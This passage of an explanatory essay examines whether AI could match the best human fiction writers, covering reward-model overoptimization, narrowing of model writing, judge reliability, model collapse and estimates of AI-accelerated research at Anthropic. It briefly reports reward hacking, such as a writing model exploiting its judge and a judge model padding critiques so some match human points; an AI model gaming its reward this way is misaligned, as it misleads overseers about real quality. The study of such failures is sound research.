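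Random errors like those in the example can't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. Systematic faults in the judge are a likely cause. If a reward model slightly overrates similes, for example, this does little harm while most drafts contain only a few. But training rewards drafts with more of them, until the model being trained writes pages full of similes that score very well.

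Collecting more human choices improves the judge, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain they could get grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double it. The requests ranged from programming to mathematics, and a model again replaced human raters, so the rule may not hold for people's judgements of fiction.

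*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied fiction directly. The researchers trained a large model on Reddit votes for 21,000 pairs of stories and used it as a stand-in for readers. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its choices and used each judge to train a model to write stories. In one run, the large model's rating of the stories rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the version at the peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one. Stories from a model trained with a judge that had no special training were rated 542 by the same point.

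More accurate judges often trained worse writers. Judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the large model more often than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once trained the writer with the higher peak rating. One judge also trained a better writer at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues didn't establish the cause. One possible reason is that developers measure a judge's accuracy on stories by people, but in training the judge compares stories from a model that has learned to produce what it prefers. No person rated the stories, and when a different model compared some of them, it preferred those by writers trained with the judges that answered at once in only 42 of 80 cases.

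### How training narrows writing

In one of these runs, when the large model's ratings peaked, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that nearly all the others start the same way.

Released chatbots also write more predictably than professional authors. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of stories from *The New Yorker* and from a collection by workshop writers. Each model wrote the next sentence, then assigned probabilities to the tokens in its own sentence and in the author's. Sui compared the sentences using the pretraining penalty, which is the negative logarithm of each token's probability. The penalty was two to four times as high for the author's sentences as for the model's. If a model typically assigned its own tokens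 a probability of 37%, it would have assigned the author's tokens about 14% at a ratio of two, or about 2% at a ratio of four.

A model assigns high probability to its own sentences, so part of the gap comes from the method. Sui also used a measure designed to cancel this advantage, and a gap remained. Comparing models before and after their chatbot training gives more direct evidence about training, and it shows that narrowing is common but not inevitable. The ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.9 for one small Gemma model but hardly changed for a Llama model and a Mistral model. In the OLMo 2 family, the increase fell from 38% in the smallest model to 8% in the largest.

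Less predictable writing isn't necessarily better, since random words are the least predictable of all. Sui found that less predictable passages scored higher for quality, but the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.11, so predictability accounted for about 1% of the differences in scores. The scores came from a reward model, not from readers.

Different models often give similar answers too. Jiang and colleagues sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared answers using numerical representations of their meaning, so that two answers with the same meaning score close to 1. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers one model gave to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a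 river. Two models in the same family gave the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the effect. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

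Jiang and colleagues also did not compare the models with people, who have described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the answers used the river metaphor. They tried to collect human answers on a small scale but suspected that AI had written most of what they received. Without a human figure, nobody can say how much of the models' use of the metaphor comes from training and how much from the language itself.

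### Raters' liking for the familiar

The proposed cause is that people prefer text that feels familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that raters favour answers to which a pretrained model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these raters' preferences perfectly would also learn this bias, so collecting more ratings from them wouldn't remove it.

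Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Aouad and colleagues give the ideal result of training that limits how far a model may move from its starting point. If p(y) is the original probability of text y and r(y) is its score, the new probability is proportional to

p(y) × e^(b·r(y)),

where b sets how strongly training follows the score. Suppose that the score is true quality plus a × ln p(y), a small bonus for familiarity. The new probability is then proportional to

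p(y)^(1 + ab) × e^(b × quality).

The second factor is the same for all equally good texts, so among them the bonus is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + ab). If ab is 1, the temperature is 0.5, and an opening the model used 10% of the time can almost disappear, even though nobody thought it was worse.

Studies reviewed in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) support part of this account. One found that fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and that training on preferences then reduced it. But another traced a stock pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories that one open model was trained on after pretraining. Raters' taste can't be the whole explanation if some clichés come directly from the training texts. Developers can delete those texts much more easily than they can change what people like.

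### Remedies tried in 2025 and 2026

One way to improve the judge is to train it on expert edits. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They counted each edited version as better than the draft, so the model could learn from small, specific improvements. On a benchmark of 4,729 judgements, most of them by experts, the model was right 74% of the time and GPT-4o 41%. GPT-4o did worse than chance because it tended to choose machine-written text over human text, much as automatic judges favoured AI translations. In one example, a language model chose its own paragraph over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

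The researchers then tested whether this judge could improve new writing. They took 100 drafts by AI models, had a model generate 20 edited versions of each and let the judge choose one. Nine professional writers, who didn't know which version was which, ranked the judge's choice, a randomly selected edit and the original draft from best to worst. The judge's choices had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the drafts. Expert data therefore helped, and the judge's selection improved the drafts more than editing alone did.

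Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu still considered the results far below expert writing. When models received detailed instructions, the judge gave the best of them about 7 out of 10, while MFA writers working from the same instructions got 8.6. This gap is weaker evidence than the writers' rankings because the researchers had partly built it in. Before scoring these texts, they had trained the judge to give 10 to paragraphs by five prizewinning authors and 7.5 to published work by MFA students.

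Another approach is to stop the writing model from exploiting the reward model that judges it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compared ordinary training with training that adds penalties and adjusts them along the way. Under ordinary training, the reward model's score for creative writing kept rising while results on a separate benchmark got worse. With the penalties, the benchmark results improved for much longer and ended above ordinary training's best. The penalties delay the problem, but the benchmark is also an imperfect judge.

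Rubrics replace one overall judgement with a list of criteria, such as whether the dialogue reveals character. *LitBench* suggests rubrics as a next step for fiction, but there is still no good evidence that they produce better stories. A story-writing model could also exploit the criteria, as a judge model did in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). The judge was rewarded for mentioning the same points as human critics, and it learned to write far too many criticisms so that some would match. Rubrics have a further weakness at the top human level, because a list based on existing books can't include what a new kind of book will do well.

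*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that reward variety directly. One favours answers that are good but rare, and another scores novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Verbalized sampling, which needs less computation, prompts the model to list several answers with their probabilities and then picks from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it about as effective as simply asking for many answers. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) changed models' parameters directly. In a test that asks for unrelated words, a quarter of the unaltered models' words came from the ten they used most often. The change cut that share by about 10 percentage points.

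Even rewording a request can make models' answers more varied, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they asked for metaphors that avoided clichés or told models to imagine they were surprising poets. In the most effective versions, the most common idea's share fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

So the loss of variety is at least partly reversible, but these tests measured how much answers differ, not whether the unusual ones were good. The strongest result in prose so far came from fine-tuning models on individual authors' books. This needs no reward model, because the author has already made the judgements, but it can only teach a model to write like authors whose books already exist.

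### Is judging easier than writing?

Optimists can point out that most people who recognize a great novel couldn't write one. If the same is true of AI, a system could learn to judge writing first and then use its judgement to improve its own. Some evidence supports this. The judge trained on about 1,000 edited paragraphs was a small model that can't write stories at all, yet it judged writing better than any of the chatbots in the comparison. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, larger judges often trained better writers even when the judge was already bigger than the writer, though the researchers warn that this doesn't show whether judging or writing is harder.

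Combining judges also helps. If each of 25 readers has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality and they make independent errors, their average has a correlation of

0.3 × √25 / √(1 + 24 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.84.

Choosing from 100 drafts with that panel gives an expected quality of 2.1 standard deviations, instead of 0.75 with one reader.

At the top, however, judging gets harder because the works being compared are closer in quality. When the expert-trained judge gave two texts scores within half a point of each other, an individual expert agreed with its choice only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the scores were more than three points apart. The example with normal distributions shows how much this matters. Take a judge with a correlation of 0.7 across all drafts, which picks the better of two about 75% of the time. Among the best 1% of drafts, true quality varies only 0.31 times as much,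 while the judge's errors are as large as ever. Its correlation there is

0.7 × 0.31 / √(1 − 0.7² + 0.7² × 0.31²) ≈ 0.29,

and it picks the better draft only about 59% of the time. A judge that is good at rejecting poor stories may therefore be of little use for telling a very good one from a great one. A proof checker doesn't have this problem.

Averaging a panel's ratings also can't remove a preference for the familiar that all its members share, and this bias most harms original work, which is needed to match the best humans. Choosing better readers may help. MFA readers agreed with one another far more than general readers did about the quality of passages from fine-tuned models, which suggests that training in writing gives people a more consistent standard. But readers can agree and still be wrong, because a book that changes what people admire will at first look worse by the standard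 they already share.

Developers could also use human panels instead of reward models. If a novel takes eight hours to read and each of 25 people judges the same 100 novels, the panel needs 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. A large company could pay for that once, but not for the many thousands of rounds that reinforcement learning needs. For 100 poems that take two minutes each to read, the same panel needs about 83 hours in total. If human judgement remains the best guide to quality, AI should therefore reach top human level in poems and very short stories well before novels.

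## Whether recursion compounds or degrades

Human panels are too slow for most training, so a system that works on its own output usually relies on its own judgement or another model's. How far it improves depends on how good that judgement is and whether new information enters the loop, such as a fact, an experimental result or a reader's opinion. With a poor judge and no new information, a system can only rearrange what it already had, and it may lose some of it.

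### Revising a draft

In the simplest loop, a system writes a draft, criticizes it and rewrites it, as the agents in the translation study did. The critic can be the same model with different instructions, or several models can read one another's work. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried the second arrangement on science-fiction stories of about 300 words. It used three copies of a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each given a different character, such as a "humanistic" or an "ecological" writer.

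1. Each copy wrote its own story from the same prompt.
2. Each read the other two drafts and commented on matters such as originality, imagery and character.
3. Each revised its own story with the help of the comments it received, without seeing how the others had revised theirs.

The copies did this for three rounds. Li and colleagues hid the revised drafts because agents that keep reading one another's latest versions tend to write more and more alike. GPT-4o then scored every story from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including character depth and world-building.

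| Method | Average scores on the five qualities |
|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 3.40–3.63 |
| A "teacher" model advises the writers | 3.43–3.73 |
| Models debate one another's drafts | 3.65–3.80 |
| Models discuss and read one another's drafts | 3.73–3.94 |
| Blind review | 3.96–4.04 |

A 1-billion-parameter model with blind review also scored higher than the larger model did without it, though blind review takes about nine times as much computation as a single attempt.

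The standard deviation of the scores fell from about 1.1 to about 0.3, a larger change than the rise in the average. This suggests that review may mostly have fixed bad stories. If one story in ten scored 0 and all the others scored 4, the average would be 3.6 and the standard deviation 1.2, close to the single model's results. Review could then have raised the average to 4 by fixing only the failures, which would not bring the system closer to matching the best human writers because its good stories would be no better.

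The evidence that review helped comes from GPT-4o's ratings and from formulas that measure how much a story's words and meaning differ from those of 1,003 classic science-fiction novels. Random text would also score well on some of those formulas. Nine students gave the reviewed stories almost the same average ratings as GPT-4o did, but they did not rate the other methods' stories. The scale also leaves little room for higher scores, since GPT-4o's own stories, written with the same method, scored only 4.0 to 4.3.

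Further rounds of revision soon stopped helping. Scores on most of the five qualities peaked in the third round, while scores for scientific concepts and logic rose slightly until the fourth and then fell. Using more than three agents lowered every score.

A small model shows why gains run out. Suppose that a rewrite makes a story one point better with probability p and one point worse otherwise. The system compares the two versions and keeps the one it prefers, and it chooses correctly with probability c. The expected change in each round is

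p·c − (1 − p)(1 − c) = p + c − 1.

Early on, half of all rewrites might be improvements, and with a judge that is right 70% of the time, the story gains an average of 0.2 points a round. Once the story is good, perhaps only one rewrite in five improves it, and with the same judge it loses an average of 0.1 points a round. A better judge delays the point at which revision starts to do harm, and a perfect one removes it, so a system with a proof checker can keep revising a proof until it is correct. A system could also stop once revision started to do harm, but it would have to rely on the same unreliable judge to detect this.

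Revision works better if the critic learns something the writer didn't know. A program that crashes, a date that turns out to be wrong or a reader who laughs in the wrong place gives a system information it couldn't get by rereading its draft.

### Training on model output

If a developer trains each model only on text from the one before, errors can build up even when every model fits its training data as well as possible. In the simplest example, the developer draws n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ² and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The new mean is the average of the numbers, and the new variance is their average squared distance from that mean.

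This variance is slightly too small, because the average of a sample always lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The average squared distance from the true mean is σ², and the sample's own average differs from the true mean by σ²/n in squared terms. The expected new variance is therefore

σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (n − 1)/n.

If we draw n numbers from the new distribution and keep repeating the process, the expected variance after t generations is σ² × [(n − 1)/n]ᵗ. With n = 100 and t = 100, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 times the original.

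The median chain keeps only about 13% of its variance, less than this average, because a few chains keep most of theirs by chance and pull the average up. The mean also moves, typically ending up about 0.8 of the original standard deviations from where it started after 100 generations, so the final distribution is too narrow and in the wrong place. Larger samples only postpone the loss. With n = 10,000, the expected variance falls to 37% after 10,000 generations.

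When each model trains on the previous one's output, language loses its rare features first. Suppose a striking construction appears in one sentence in 1,000 and the next model trains on 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A model trained only on those sentences will never use the construction, and neither will its successors. Common phrases are very unlikely to disappear this way. The loss would harm literature more than instruction manuals, because good prose depends heavily on unusual choices.

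Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024 with their *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a language model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. When they gave the ninth model the start of a passage about medieval churches, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell much less when every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles.

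Developers don't normally throw away their old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), in which each generation adds its output to everything that came before. For a simple statistical model, they proved that if new data replaces old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds

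1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its original value. By generation t, the newest output makes up only 1/t of the data, so its errors shift the result by about 1/t and add about 1/t² to the squared error. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved in a similar way.

Developers can therefore avoid collapse as long as they keep their human text. This is easy for text people wrote before chatbots became common, but harder for new text from the web, because detectors such as Pangram miss most of the output of models fine-tuned on a single author.

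### What filtering adds

Keeping the old data prevents a decline but doesn't produce improvement. Improvement requires choosing which outputs the next model learns from. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues trained models on model output for two tasks, a matrix calculation and summarizing news articles. Performance collapsed when they used the output unfiltered, but selecting among the outputs first could prevent this, even with an imperfect selector.

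The normal distribution also shows how far selection can go. Suppose that a perfect judge keeps the better half of a model's drafts, and that the next model learns to write drafts with the same average and spread as those. The average rises by 0.80 standard deviations, but the spread shrinks to 0.60 of what it was. The next round therefore adds only 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, and the one after that 0.29. In total, the average can rise by

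0.80 / (1 − 0.60) = 2.0

standard deviations. Then progress stops, because the drafts no longer differ in quality and the judge has nothing to select.

Stricter selection, keeping only the best 1% of drafts, would raise the average further, by 3.9 standard deviations in total. If the drafts started at the level of the average skilled writer and varied as much as writers do, their average would reach about the level of the best five in 100,000. But this gain requires a perfect judge. A weak judge reduces the gain from every round, and a biased one leads the models towards whatever it overrates.

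The loop needs new variety to get past the point where selection stops. AlphaZero's search supplied it, and a model working on proofs can find it by trying methods from other fields. In fiction, a developer can raise the sampling temperature, mix human books back in, or have the model revise each draft at length, and the first two are easy. Most of the new outputs will be bad, so the judge becomes more important as the loop goes on.

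### How much human text is left

Developers may come to rely on model output because they run out of human text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable human writing, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all up between 2026 and 2032.

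LeCun estimates that a large model already trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. If training sets started at 30 trillion and doubled every year, they would reach 300 trillion in a little over three years. Developers can get more out of the available text by training on it more than once, though a model learns less from each repetition.

Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a data shortage fairly smoothly by training models on records of the models' own actions in simulations and in the real world. For example, an agent that tries to fix a program creates a record of what it tried and whether it worked, without anyone having to write it. In November, TheZvi quoted METR as seeing no sign that a lack of data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of such limits had changed several times during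 its investigation.

The supply of great literature is already tiny. A thousand great novels of 150,000 tokens each total 150 million tokens, or 0.0005% of a 30-trillion-token training set. People add only a few such books a year, and an agent can't produce more of them just by acting in the world. So when ordinary text runs out has little bearing on whether AI can match the best novelists. It would matter much more if models learned to get as much out of a great novel as a gifted young writer does.

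### When research speeds itself up

The third loop brings in new information from experiments, so neither of the mathematical limits above applies to it. But AI that speeds up AI research doesn't automatically produce ever faster progress, because each further improvement may also be harder to find. Let A stand for how capable AI is. A simple model is

yearly growth rate of A = k × A^(s − h),

where k sets the starting pace, s measures how strongly better AI speeds up research, and h measures how fast further improvements get harder. Growth accelerates only if s is larger than h. If the two are equal, A grows by the same percentage every year. If h is larger, growth slows down even though AI is helping more than ever.

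The outcome is very sensitive to these two numbers. Suppose that the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each doubling makes research 40% faster, but the next doubling takes 30% more work. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.3/1.4, or about 11 months, and each later one is also about 7% shorter than the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

12 / (1 − 1.3/1.4) = 168 months.

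In this model, A becomes infinite after 14 years. Swapping the two percentages makes each doubling take about 8% longer than the last, and the twenty-first takes more than four years.

Genewein and colleagues call growth of the first kind hyperbolic and expect some friction to flatten it into an S-shaped curve long before it would reach infinity. Nobody knows whether AI would pass the best human writers before the flattening begins.

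One source of friction is work that AI can't speed up. Suppose that AI makes a share f of the original research time m times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/m).

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job gets done 3.6 times as fast. If AI does that 80% instantly, the whole job gets done 1/0.2 = 5 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 5 times unless AI also speeds up the remaining 20%.

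This rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, already affects Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, so human review has become the constraint. The company can ease this constraint by letting AI do more of the reviewing, but it would then know less about what its systems contain. The speed of other steps, such as long training runs, depends on how many chips a company owns.

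### How much AI speeds up Anthropic

In September Anthropic published its first figures for how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figures use a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading corresponds to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or works closely with people on more than 90% of the work. It does not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

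Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to rate the work. The figures also measure AI's share of the work, not how fast the company moves. If the 26% were a share of the original research time and Claude did all of it instantly, the pace would rise only 1.35-fold. For the pace to double, AI would have to make 90% of the work about 2.25 times as fast, and the gain would have to come largely from work that people and Claude share.

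In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled its pace. A private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under twice the pace, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

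The threshold matters because Anthropic uses faster research as a warning sign of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Newer estimates have superseded the August statement. METR's staff studied the question for eleven weeks, using internal data and about 15 interviews, and took no payment. Overall, they judge that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

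| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, benchmark scores including unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

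Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The choice of tasks matters too. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end.

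### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added 0.72 of that 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been 1.18. According to Infobae, METR is sure that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the explanation, but calls the 80% figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic cut material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check its reasoning.

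In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. This far higher figure is compatible with a doubling for the company as a whole. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the speed of the rest, all the work together would get done about twice as fast. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers.

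Such answers deserve distrust, because people's estimates of their own speed have proved unreliable. METR ran experiments that measured how long open-source programmers took on tasks with and without permission to use AI. In early 2025, they took 19% longer when allowed to use it. In a later study, reported in February, METR (2026) found that returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both results could be due to chance. The real gain may have been larger, because some of the programmers and tasks that would have benefited most dropped out of the experiment. Even so, taking 18% less time makes someone only about 1.2 times as fast.

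Progress can also speed up without a loop that feeds itself. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability since 2023 and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the measures had sped up. For those three, two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, predicted best. The change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method that gives progress a one-time increase in pace produces this pattern. If AI research were already compounding, the line should keep bending upwards, though the bend might be too slight to see in three years of data.

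METR's finding is newer and covers models that outsiders can't use, so it is better evidence of an acceleration in 2026. But it shows only one increase in pace, and the growth model's outcome depends on what happens next. If AI doubles the speed of research but the next advance takes three times as much work, progress will slow. METR saw no strong sign of such diminishing returns. People still direct the research. METR heard that Anthropic's gains come mainly from AI assistance, and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic summarized the conclusion by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat.

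OpenAI's evidence is thinner. In September it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. Its success rate on shorter tasks in October was 46%, which fits that claim only if the intern often fails and people choose its tasks carefully. Such a system leaves much of the work to people, and Naam's criticism about slow progress in reliability applies to it too.

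### Whether faster AI research helps writers' rivals

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. An automated researcher improves whatever its experiments measure, so if it tests new training methods on programming problems, it will keep the ones that produce better programs. Those methods may also improve prose, or they may make it worse without anyone noticing, as when training on raters' preferences made stories more alike.

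Some discoveries would help with every task, including writing. Cheaper computation allows more drafts, and a longer context helps a model follow through in chapter 30 on what it set up in chapter 2. Literature would benefit most from a way to learn from fewer examples, because great books are scarce. Companies want this for commercial reasons, since it would also let a model learn a customer's unusual software from a few files. AI research could therefore remove an important obstacle to great novels even if nobody set out to do so.

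Faster research also makes neglected subjects cheaper to work on. When skilled researchers are scarce, companies assign them to programming, which brings in the most money. If AI agents could do most of a research project for a few thousand dollars, a publisher or a university could afford to study how to train a model to write fiction.

People would still have to read the results. A panel needs 20,000 hours to judge 100 novels, which is far too many for each step of reinforcement learning but affordable for testing a finished method. If 1,250 people read two novels each, they can finish within a week, and at $25 an hour the test costs $500,000. An AI company could run a hundred of these tests for $50 million. The readers' time limits how many methods researchers can compare, but not nearly enough to rule out large improvements over 33 years.

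Philosophy is harder to speed up in this way. Developers with more money can hire more readers of novels, but few people can tell whether an argument about free will is new and important, and they often disagree. An automated researcher could produce a thousand arguments in an afternoon, but the same few dozen specialists would have to assess them.
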